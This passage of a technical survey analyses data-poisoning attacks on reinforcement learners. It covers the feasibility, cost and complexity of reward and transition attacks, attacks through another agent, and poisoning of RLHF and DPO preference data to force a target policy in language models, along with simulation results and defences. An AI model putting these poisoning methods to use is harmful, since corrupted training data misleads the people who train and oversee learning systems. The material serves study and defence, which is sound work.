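With γ = 0.9, the second threshold is 19 times the first. In an MDP with one state and two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. Changing each reward by slightly more than 0.5 is enough in this MDP, so the upper threshold is not exact. A smaller threshold, based on the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, guarantees that the learner ends up with its true best policy. Designers therefore have a reason to choose rewards that clearly separate good actions from bad ones.

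A fixed attack can also be slow, because the learner has to try every action in every state. With random exploration, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attack avoids this delay by steering the learner. It picks the target state farthest from the start, adjusts the rewards so that the learner heads there, and corrects the table entries for that state. It then moves on to the next target state without undoing its earlier corrections.

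If the attacker targets k states, the bound on the number of steps contains a term proportional to (|A|/q)^k, where q is the exploration probability. With two actions and q = 0.1, this term grows by a factor of 20 with each additional target state. The bound is therefore polynomial in the number of states only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S| and travel times are also polynomial, as in grid worlds. The attack also needs larger changes. On a five-state chain where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, the fixed attack works above Δ = 0.132, while the fast attack needs Δ of about 1 to stay below the limit.

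Neither attack is necessarily optimal. To look for better ones, Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as a control problem whose state consists of the learner's latest experience and its whole Q-table. The learner's update rule becomes part of the problem's dynamics, so no separate lower-level problem remains. The Q-table contains |S| · |A| real numbers, so the standard methods for finite MDPs don't apply. Zhang and colleagues therefore use deep reinforcement learning to find good attacks.

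An optimal attack may also not exist. The set of successful tables excludes ties, so a sequence of better and better attacks may converge to one that fails. Zhang and colleagues replace the count of bad steps with a continuous measure that includes a margin. This removes one source of jumps, but the learner's choice of action still changes abruptly at a tie.

### A victim that has stopped learning

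If the victim follows a fixed policy, attacking it is an ordinary planning problem in a larger MDP. To build this MDP, McMahan and colleagues divide each step into four moments at which the attacker can intervene: when the environment enters a state, when the victim observes it, when the victim acts, and when the reward arrives. At each moment, the attacker chooses from a set of manipulations it considers safe or feasible. The attacker's reward can be the negative of the victim's, or it can be 1 when the victim's action matches a target policy and 0 otherwise.

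The attacker's MDP has one state for each possible situation at each of the four moments in a step of the original task. If the original task has ten states, ten observations, four actions and three possible rewards, the attacker's MDP has 10 + 100 + 400 + 1,200 = 1,710 states. The discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), because each original step now takes four steps. The MDP is finite, so an optimal attack always exists. If the attacker doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy, it can learn an attack by ordinary reinforcement learning.

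Splitting the step also helps in large environments with linear structure. If a single transition covered both the victim's choice and the environment's response, its probability would contain the product of their probabilities. After the split, each transition depends on only one of them and stays linear, so standard methods for linear environments still work.

McMahan and colleagues extend the construction to victims with a finite memory, which requires a larger MDP. A Q-learner is also a fixed rule with a memory, but its memory is a table of real numbers. The same idea therefore gives an exact polynomial-time method for a finished policy but only approximations for a Q-learner.

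When the attacker can falsify observations, the victim's own problem is hard because the victim cannot be sure which state it is in. Even against one known attack, it has to plan with partial information, which is NP-hard.

If the attacker does not falsify observations, the victim can solve two cases in polynomial time, provided that it sees the true state and that rewards take finitely many values if the attacker can alter them. In the first case, the attacker wants to minimise the victim's reward, so the two play a turn-based zero-sum game. In the second, the task has a fixed number of steps, and the attacker can have any goal. The attacker sees the victim's action before responding, so the victim gains nothing by randomising. It can try each action in each state, predict the attacker's response, and work backwards from the last step. Taking turns thus avoids the computational hardness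 of committing to a strategy in stochastic games where both players move at once.

### Influence through another agent

An attacker who cannot change rewards or transitions directly may still control another agent in the same environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. The attacker replaces the other agent's default policy during training, and the victim learns a near-optimal response. The attacker tries to keep the change to the default policy small.

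The simplest example has one step. The other agent plays a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching it, 0 for failing to match it, and r for doing nothing. By default the other agent plays a, so the victim does too. The attacker wants doing nothing to earn the victim at least ε more than any other action. If the attacker makes the other agent play a with probability q, the victim's best alternative earns the larger of q and 1 − q, which is at least 0.5. The attack is therefore possible only if r ≥ 0.5 + ε. An attacker that could change the rewards would raise r to 1 + ε.

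For example, let r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. The lowest-cost attack plays a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. Each probability changes by 0.4, so the cost is 0.8.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in larger environments it is NP-hard to decide whether any successful attack exists. They reduce 3SAT to the attack problem, inspired by a similar reduction for stochastic games. The problem is again hard because unknowns are multiplied together, since the other agent's policy affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state. Mohammadi and colleagues also note that nobody had formally analysed the complexity of transition attacks, where a similar product appears.

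If a successful attack exists, so does an optimal one. This follows from the paper's definitions. The other agent's policies form a compact set, and the victim's discounted scores depend continuously on them. The target policy has to beat every policy that departs from it in a state it visits. If a sequence of successful attacks converges, its limit is also a successful attack, because any state the target policy visits in the limit is also visited under attacks late enough in the sequence, so every requirement that applies in the limit carries over from the sequence.

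The problem is easy to solve if the other agent doesn't affect the transitions and the target policy visits every state. The occupancies are then fixed, the victim's rewards are linear in the other agent's policy, and finding the optimal attack is a convex programme. A linear programme finds the other agent's policy that gives the target policy the largest margin, and the attack is feasible exactly when this margin is at least ε.

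Mohammadi and colleagues also bound the cost in this case, and their upper bound matches the strategy of mixing the default policy with the largest-margin policy. In the one-step example, the target trails by 0.3 under the default policy and leads by 0.2 under the largest-margin policy, in which the other agent plays a and b equally often. To reach a lead of 0.1, the attacker needs a mixture with 80% of the largest-margin policy, which again gives q = 0.6. The upper bound on the cost is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, twice the true value. Their general lower bound is 0.15.

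For the hard case, Mohammadi and colleagues repeat a convex step. They treat the current occupancies as fixed, improve the other agent's policy slightly, and recompute the occupancies. If the search finds no attack, the attacker cannot tell whether the attack is impossible or the search missed it.

### Large state spaces with linear structure

An attacker can always force one policy with rewards if it can freely set a separate reward for each state-action pair. In a large environment, a learner usually describes each pair by a list of d features φ(s, a) and estimates rewards from them. In a *linear MDP*, the reward at step h of an episode is the inner product φ(s, a) · θ_h, where θ_h is a vector of d unknown parameters, and the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. Changing one parameter changes the rewards of many pairs at once.

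Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact condition for when such an MDP is attackable in the sense defined earlier, that is, against every low-regret learner and at a vanishing cost per episode. The attacker solves a convex programme that looks for new parameters θ†_h and the largest possible margin ε* such that:

- in every state that the target policy visits, its action has a Q-value at least ε* above every other action's;
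- the rewards for the target's actions in those states do not change;
- the Euclidean norm of each θ†_h is at most √d.

The MDP is attackable if and only if ε* is positive. The programme always has a solution, because the true parameters meet the last two conditions and the margin may be negative.

The features can protect a learner from attack. Suppose there is one state, one step and three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The third action's reward is always the average of the other two, so whatever parameters the attacker chooses, it can at most tie for the highest reward. Therefore ε* = 0 and the attack fails.

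The attacker can force the first action. Suppose the true parameters are (0.2, 0.8). The attacker has to keep the first parameter at 0.2 but can lower the second to −1.4, where the norm reaches √2. The rewards are then 0.2, −1.4 and −0.6, so the first action is best by a margin of 0.8.

If ε* is positive, the attack presents the rewards from the programme, which require no changes to the true rewards while the learner follows the target, so the argument for low-regret learners above applies. One low-regret learner that resists is enough to prove the converse, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits linear Q-functions. If an attack on it succeeded with little change to the rewards, its own estimates would yield a solution of the programme with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible when ε* is negative. Their argument for ε* = 0 covers only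 attacks of the form that the programme describes.

The protection therefore depends on the learner's features. If the learner kept a separate estimate for each of the three actions, an attacker could lead it to prefer the third, because the third estimate would not have to be the average of the other two.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also construct an attack that doesn't require knowing the parameters. It first alters rewards to steer the learner towards the target while estimating what it needs, then switches to penalising other actions. Under several conditions, including a particular type of learner and enough varied experience, the attack cost over T episodes grows at most like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Another attack may still succeed if the procedure reports failure, which means only that it couldn't certify one.

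### Policies learned from human comparisons

In the last case, the training data are people's preferences between pairs of trajectories, or between pairs of answers from a language model, rather than rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner fits a reward function to these preferences and then looks for a policy that does well under it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preferences, without fitting a separate reward function. Both methods often penalise departures from a reference policy, such as the model before this training.

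In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many comparisons an attacker has to add to force a target policy. If some number is enough, there is a smallest such number, so an optimal attack exists whenever a feasible one does.

The feasibility guarantee requires that, for any vector z, the attacker can find two trajectories whose features differ by z. For a language model, this means finding two answers whose features differ by z, which may be difficult in practice. The guarantee also requires the target policy to be deterministic if the RLHF learner ignores the reference policy. Otherwise, the target and reference policies must both be log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability is linear in its features, apart from a normalising term.

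The number needed follows from the way the learner fits its rewards. Suppose that there are no genuine comparisons, and that the attacker adds n copies of one comparison with feature difference z. The learner chooses reward parameters ω to minimise

n · log(1 + exp(−ω · z)) + (λ/2) · ‖ω‖²,

where λ > 0 controls how strongly it prefers small parameters. At the minimum, x = ω · z satisfies

λ‖ω‖² = n · x/(1 + exp(x)).

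Each comparison contributes x/(1 + exp(x)) to a sum that must reach λ‖ω‖² for the attacker to produce the parameters ω. The contribution is at most about 0.278, reached near x = 1.28. It is small if the two trajectories are almost alike or if the learner already predicts the answer confidently. The attacker therefore needs at least λ‖ω‖²/0.278 comparisons, whichever ones it uses. With λ = 1 and ‖ω‖ = 5, that is 90 comparisons.

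For an RLHF learner without a reference policy, the attacker can find the smallest suitable ω by solving a convex programme, because the neighbour constraints are linear in ω. The norm of ω is proportional to the required margin, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the margin. With an exact planner, any positive margin suffices. If there are also no other data, one suitable comparison is enough, because it determines the direction of ω, and rescaling all rewards doesn't change the best policy.

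Genuine comparisons pull the learner away from the desired parameters ω†, so the attacker's added comparisons have to outweigh them. The printed construction points the added comparisons along ω†, which is correct only when there is no genuine data. When there is, they have to point along the gradient of the learner's loss on that data at ω†. With this change, the number of added comparisons given in the theorem is still enough as long as the gradient has a positive inner product with ω†.

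With a reference policy and N genuine comparisons, the upper bound of Nika and colleagues is about

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2N · ‖ω†‖/(1 − γ)²)/0.278.

For a one-step task with γ = 0, N = 10,000, λ = 1 and ‖ω†‖ = 1, the bound is about 72,000 comparisons, or seven times the genuine data, so it doesn't show that such attacks need little data. It covers the worst case, in which every genuine comparison opposes the attacker. If the genuine data already favour the target, the attacker may not have to add any.

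For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Let D be the distance between the parameters of the target and the reference policy, and suppose that the attacker has to bring the learner's parameters within a distance r of the target's. It then needs at least about

λ · (D − r)²/0.278 − N

comparisons. With λ = 1, D = 10, r = 1 and no genuine data, this is about 290. With 1,000 genuine comparisons, the bound is negative and says nothing.

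Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target moves away from the reference policy. The comparison is less clear in a one-step task where both methods use the same features. There, the RLHF parameters that produce the target have norm βD, where β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The number of comparisons that is enough for an attack then grows with D² for both methods, and is roughly 1/β² times as large for DPO as for RLHF. With D = 10, β = 0.1 and no genuine data, four comparisons are enough for RLHF and about 290 for DPO. These figures also assume the same λ for both methods, although λ restricts reward parameters in RLHF and policy parameters in DPO.

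The table compares these cases with the original convex programme.

| Case | Does an optimal attack exist? | Is the attack feasible? | How hard is it to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, one target policy | Yes | Always, if rewards are unlimited | Convex programme |
| Transitions | If feasible | Not always | Not convex; complexity not established |
| Transitions, target's own unchanged | If feasible | Less often | One small convex problem per non-target pair |
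| Low-regret learner, target's rewards unchanged | Yes, among fixed reward changes | Always, if rewards are unlimited | Closed form |
| Q-learner, adaptive attack | Not guaranteed | Depends on the limit Δ | Approximate methods |
| Victim with a fixed policy | Yes | Always, since no policy has to be forced | Polynomial time; the defence can be NP-hard |
| Influence through another agent | If feasible | Not always | NP-hard even to decide feasibility |
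| Linear MDP, bounded parameters | A largest margin exists; the programme does not minimise cost | Exactly when ε* > 0 | Convex programme |
| Human comparisons | If feasible | Yes, if the attacker can construct any comparison | Convex for RLHF with no genuine data or reference policy; otherwise bounds |

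## What simulations of attack algorithms show

The cost of a successful simulated attack is an upper bound on the minimum cost. Anyone can check the attack, however it was found, by solving the learner's problem under the tampered rewards or transitions. The simulation does not rule out a lower-cost attack, which would require a proof, such as a convex solver's guarantee, or an exhaustive search. A non-exhaustive search that finds no attack is even weaker evidence, because it may have missed one. These limitations matter most for attacks with no convex formulation, where simulations are often the only evidence about cost.

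### Run times on a chain of states

In 2020, Rakhsha and colleagues timed their attacks on a chain of four states, s0 to s3, with the actions "left" and "right". An action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state is random. The reward is 0.5 in s1 and s2 and −0.5 in s3, while the reward in s0 varied between tests. The target policy is to always go right. They then lengthened the chain to 100 states.

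| Attack | Method | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, target's own unchanged | Closed form | 0.0003 s | 0.62 s |
| Rewards | Convex programme | 0.011 s | 0.83 s |
| Transitions, target's own unchanged | Small convex problems | 0.034 s | 1.17 s |
| Transitions | Heuristic search | 3.3 s | 157 s |

The first three rows give times for finding a true optimum, and they fit the theory that these problems are tractable. The last row gives the time for a heuristic that solves the restricted transition problem repeatedly from different starting points. The heuristic took about 100 times as long as solving that problem once (97 times with four states, 134 times with 100 states), so the 157 seconds mostly reflect the number of starting points. This test doesn't measure how long it would take to find an optimal transition attack.

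The general attacks could have a much lower cost than the restricted ones against a planner, but the restricted attacks had the lower cost against a learner still in training. In 20 runs with UCRL, a standard low-regret algorithm, the average cost per step shrank over time only for attacks that did not change the target's own rewards or transitions, as the theory predicts.

Reward attacks succeeded at every margin tested, from 0 to 1. Rakhsha and colleagues report that transition attacks were infeasible at margins above 0.85. A convex solver can establish infeasibility for the restricted transition attack, but the heuristic used for the general one cannot.

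Much larger margins are possible if the reward in s0 is −2.5, the value used in the tests with UCRL. In a construction derived for this report, "left" leads to s0 from every state. "Right" keeps the learner in s1 for 1,000 steps at a time on average, then sends it to s0 for about 20 steps and brings it back through s3 and s2. The target policy then scores about 0.44. A learner that goes left in any one state keeps ending up in s0 and scores below −2, so the margin is above 2. The lower limit on each transition probability, here 0.0001 times its original value, barely changes the scores. If a search with that reward in s0 found no attacks with margins above 0.85, it would therefore have missed attacks that exist.

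### Local search over admissible policies

For admissible sets, the hard part is choosing which policy to force. Banihashem and colleagues use a local search for this:

1. Start with the admissible policy that has the highest true score, and estimate the cost of forcing it.
2. Go through the states that this policy visits, beginning with those where its action has the largest gap in Q to the best action. These actions are likely to be expensive to force.
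3. In each state, forbid the current action, find the best admissible policy that remains, and estimate its cost.
4. If the new policy has a lower objective value (cost minus λ times true score), adopt it, keep the ban, and return to step 2. If no single ban helps, stop.

The search must end because each adopted policy permanently removes an action. The search adopts at most |S| · (|A| − 1) new policies and tests at most |S| candidates before adopting each one. A grid with 24 states and four actions therefore needs fewer than 1,800 cost estimates, each obtained by solving a convex programme.

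Banihashem and colleagues tested the search on three small navigation tasks with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. In the first, the learner must keep away from a cliff edge on its way to a goal. In the second, three goals are worth 50, 10 and 5, and the action that leads to the richest one is forbidden because someone might hack it. In the third, the learner must stay off the grass, although it earns a reward for walking there. The table compares the search with two alternatives: forcing the admissible policy with the highest true score, and forcing the one with the smallest Q-value gap. Lower values are better.

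| Task | Highest true score | Smallest Q-value gap | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hacked action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

On the cliff task, the search never left its starting point. On the other two, it found a policy that does worse at the original task but is easier to force. In the task with the hacked action, for example, the learner goes to the goal worth 5 instead of the one worth 10. Neither of the simpler methods is reliable, since each does badly on a task where the other does better. The search still did better than both when Banihashem and colleagues varied λ and ε.

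The only guarantee is that the result is no worse than forcing the best admissible policy. An example, derived here, shows how the search can miss the optimum. Suppose the learner starts in one of two states with equal probability. In each, it can take a forbidden action with reward 1, or it can move on without an immediate reward, either to a separate state reachable only from that starting state or to a state C reachable from both. The true reward is 0.01 in the two separate states and 0 in C, and the episode then ends. With γ = 0.9 and a negligible margin, forcing the learner to use the separate states has an attack cost of about 0.84. Forcing it to use C from both starting states costs only about 0.74, because one increase in the reward at C helps in both. The search begins with the separate states. Redirecting one starting state to C costs slightly more than redirecting neither, so the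 search stops at 0.84.

Shared states of this kind also make the exact-cover instances hard. The three navigation tasks do not test how the search performs when there are many such states, and they compare it with simpler methods instead of a known optimum. The values 3.82 and 7.92 are therefore upper limits. The method also needs a table with an entry for every state and action, and Banihashem and colleagues name larger environments as the main task for later work.

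### Attacks through a second agent

For attacks through another agent in the victim's environment, Mohammadi and colleagues repeat the convex step described earlier, which treats the occupancies as fixed, and let each action probability change by at most 0.01 per step. Because the occupancies actually shift slightly with every change, the search uses a target margin 10% larger than necessary. It returns the policy with the lowest attack cost among those it has visited whose true margin is large enough.

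The experiments used a nine-state navigation task and a warehouse with ten stock levels. In the warehouse, the victim decides how much to buy and the attacker controls demand, which is random by default. The attacker wants the victim to restock to seven items whenever it has fewer. The attack search found lower-cost attacks than two variants, one that ignored cost and one that took large steps. Attack cost rose when the victim was further from optimal or when the attacker had only partial control of the other agent, and beyond some point the search found no attack.

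The step size and the weight on the margin affected how often the search found an attack, and large steps made it unstable in the warehouse. Whether an attack exists does not depend on these settings, so at least some of the failures came from the search method. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest searching over the settings too, which makes the search less likely to miss an existing attack but does not rule that out.

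For larger environments, neural networks represent both agents. The attacker's network minimises its departure from the default behaviour, minus λ times the target's lead over the victim's current policy. In each round, the victim trains for five times as many episodes as the attacker so that it stays close to a best response. In the test tasks, which have continuous states, the victim earns more the closer it is to a goal, while the attacker wants it to stop some distance away.

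Mohammadi and colleagues trained five attackers for each value of λ, and then five new victims against each attacker. Using new victims makes for a better test, because an attacker might exploit the victim it trained with in ways that do not carry over to others. With a large enough λ, the victims came closer to the target policy than under simple hand-written attacks. It was less clear whether modelling the victim helped. On a line, the attack worked better when the model of the victim trained alongside the attacker, but in the plane a victim with fixed random parameters worked about as well. On the nine-state task, the methods did not differ significantly.

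These attacks also solve a relaxed problem, in which the target policy's lead over other policies is a term in the objective instead of a constraint. A network may therefore produce a victim that only roughly follows the target.

### Attackers who don't know the environment

Li and colleagues consider an attacker that knows which states can follow each action, but not the transition probabilities. It alters rewards and next states while the learner trains, and aims for a margin in Q. The attacker could use the squared error in the Bellman equation as a penalty, but a single sampled next state would give a biased estimate of it, because the error contains an expected value over next states. For example, if a quantity is 1 or −1 with equal probability, its expected value is 0, and so is the square of that expected value, but the square of any sample is 1. To correct the bias, the attacker would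 need two independent next states from the same state and action, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

To solve this, they add a lower level of their own. For fixed Q-values and transition changes, the lower level chooses the tampered rewards that minimise the squared error in the Bellman equation. This problem has a unique solution with a simple formula, and single samples are enough to estimate its gradient. The attacker updates its rewards, Q-values and transition changes together after each batch of data. This lower level is a mathematical device, separate from the learner's own problem, which the margin constraints have already replaced.

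Li and colleagues tested the attack in one maze with γ = 0.9. The reward is −1 for a move, −5 for a grey cell and 10 for reaching the goal. The attacker wants the learner to take a route through the grey cells. In five repetitions, a Q-learner adopted the target policy, and the gap between its Q-values at the crucial junction settled at the required value of 1. When transition changes were penalised more heavily, the attack relied more on changing rewards.

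The attack doesn't use the learner's algorithm, but the experiment tests it only on Q-learning. The setting also makes learning easy, because every state-action pair supplies a new sample at each iteration, whereas a learner that chose its own actions would rarely see some pairs. Li and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to later work, so the experiment shows that the method can find a successful attack, but not how close that attack's cost is to the minimum.

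In an earlier study, *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (2021), Xu, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by deep reinforcement learning. They treat the attack as two nested MDPs, in which the attacker's state is the victim's policy and the attacker's action is a change to the victim's transitions. In one task, the victim crosses hilly terrain, and the attacker changes the height of the cells. After each change, the victim trains for a while, and the attacker receives a penalty that combines the size of the change to the environment with the distance between the victim's policy and the target policy.

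On this task, the victim took the desired action in 95% of the target states by the end of training. An adaptive reward attack achieved 40% in its basic form and 85% in a faster form. These percentages do not measure how much each attack changes. Attacks trained on one type of learner also achieved more than 80% against other types. This makes sense if the learners all end up near the best policy for the altered environment, because the attack then depends more on that policy than on how each learner reaches it. Xu, Wang and colleagues describe their test environments as quite simplistic.

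### Gradient methods and what they converge to

Much of the later theoretical work on bilevel reinforcement learning concerns gradient methods, which can handle policies with many parameters. Some of them use *implicit differentiation*. At the follower's best response y*(x), the slope of its objective f with respect to y is zero. Differentiating this condition gives

dy*/dx = −(∂²f/∂y²)⁻¹ · ∂²f/∂x∂y.

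In the earlier example of a follower that minimises −xy + 0.05y², the second derivative in y is 0.1 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the response y changes 10 times as fast as x, which matches y = 10x. The formula fails if the second derivative is zero, as it is without the quadratic term. For a neural network, the second derivative is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so in practice algorithms have to approximate the effect of its inverse.

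Penalty methods avoid second derivatives. They add κ times the policy's shortfall to the attacker's objective, as described earlier. When the best policy π* is unique, the gradient of this penalty with respect to the rewards is

κ · [ψ(π*) − ψ(π)],

where ψ lists the state-action occupancies. The penalty therefore pushes down the rewards that the learner's best policy collects and pushes up those that the desired policy π collects. In the two-room example, if π stays in room 1, the bracket is −1 for staying in room 1, 0.1 for leaving it and 0.9 for staying in room 2. At a tie, the best policy is not unique and neither is this gradient.

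*Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes the framework of Shen and colleagues as having two penalties, a value penalty, which is the shortfall just described, and a Bellman penalty, based on the learner's optimality condition in each state.

The convergence proofs rely on the regularity conditions discussed earlier. Implicit differentiation usually requires a strongly convex lower-level problem. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) reports that some penalty algorithms need only the lower-level and penalised objectives to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

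Under these conditions, the methods converge to stationary points. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proves this using a weighted sum of the leader's objective, the error in the learner's policy and the error in the learner's value estimates. On average, apart from small error terms, each step reduces this sum by an amount that depends on how far the algorithm is from a stationary point. Because the sum has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by large amounts, so the algorithm must come close to a stationary point. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026), which is not specific to reinforcement learning, also guarantees an approximate stationary point, with a penalty weight equal to the inverse of the desired accuracy.

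A stationary point may be a very poor attack, so an algorithm could satisfy every condition of a convergence theorem and still return an attack that changes almost nothing. This happens in the one-state example with rewards 1 and 0 when the learner has an entropy bonus of weight τ = 0.1 and the attacker minimises the squared Euclidean size of its change plus twice the probability that the learner takes action 1. This objective is smooth everywhere. At the true rewards, the learner takes action 1 with probability 0.99995, and small changes hardly affect this. Starting there, gradient descent stops after moving the gap between the rewards by only 0.0009, with an objective of about 2. The best attack moves the gap by about 1.26 and achieves about 0.93.

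None of these convergence results is specific to poisoning. Their usual motivation is learning from human feedback or leader-follower games, where a designer may need only a good local solution. An attacker could use the same algorithms, but the theorems would not establish the minimum value of the attacker's objective.

### Attackers trained against a learning model

The most extensive recent tests of reward attackers come from work on defence. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, study a transformer that learns a new task from the record of its own actions and rewards, without changing its parameters. An attacker can therefore mislead it after training by corrupting the rewards in that record. Here the model is at the upper level and learns to choose well from corrupted records. At the lower level, a separate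 attacker for each task trains at the same time to reduce the model's true reward.

The main test uses bandits, which are tasks with one state. These have five actions and run for 500 steps. The attacker can alter the reward at 40% of the steps and is penalised for exceeding a budget. The table gives the regret, so higher numbers mean more damage. UCB and Thompson sampling are standard bandit algorithms.

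| Victim | No attack | Attacker trained on this victim | Attacker trained on the hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened model | 13.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Same model, not hardened | 11.5 | 59.4 | 63.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 106.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 104.1 |

The attackers trained on Thompson sampling and UCB did less damage to these algorithms than attackers trained on a different victim, and the differences are larger than the margins of error. An optimal attacker would do at least as much damage as any other attacker with the same budget. The budget is imposed only as a penalty, so the attackers may have used different amounts of it, but more likely, training stopped at attacks that were not the best available.

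In a 5 × 5 grid world, where higher rewards are better for the victim, Q-learning also did worse against an attacker trained on another model than against the one trained on it. Its reward was 225.6 without an attack, 224.7 under its own attacker, and 198.1 under the attacker trained on the hardened model. Sasnauskas and colleagues had trained the attackers on Q-learning for only five rounds, compared with 300 for the attackers on the transformer, so Q-learning's own attacker probably had little effect because it was weak.

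Broadening the class of attackers changed the results even more. In another bandit test, a model hardened against fixed attacks had a regret of 22.8 under a fixed attack and 88.1 under an attacker that adapts to the victim's past behaviour. Hardening the model against adaptive attackers instead reduced its regret under adaptive attack to 37.1, but raised its regret without any attack from 13.8 to 21.3. Sasnauskas and colleagues have no proof that their training converges to an equilibrium, so a stronger adaptive attacker might still push the regret above 37.1.
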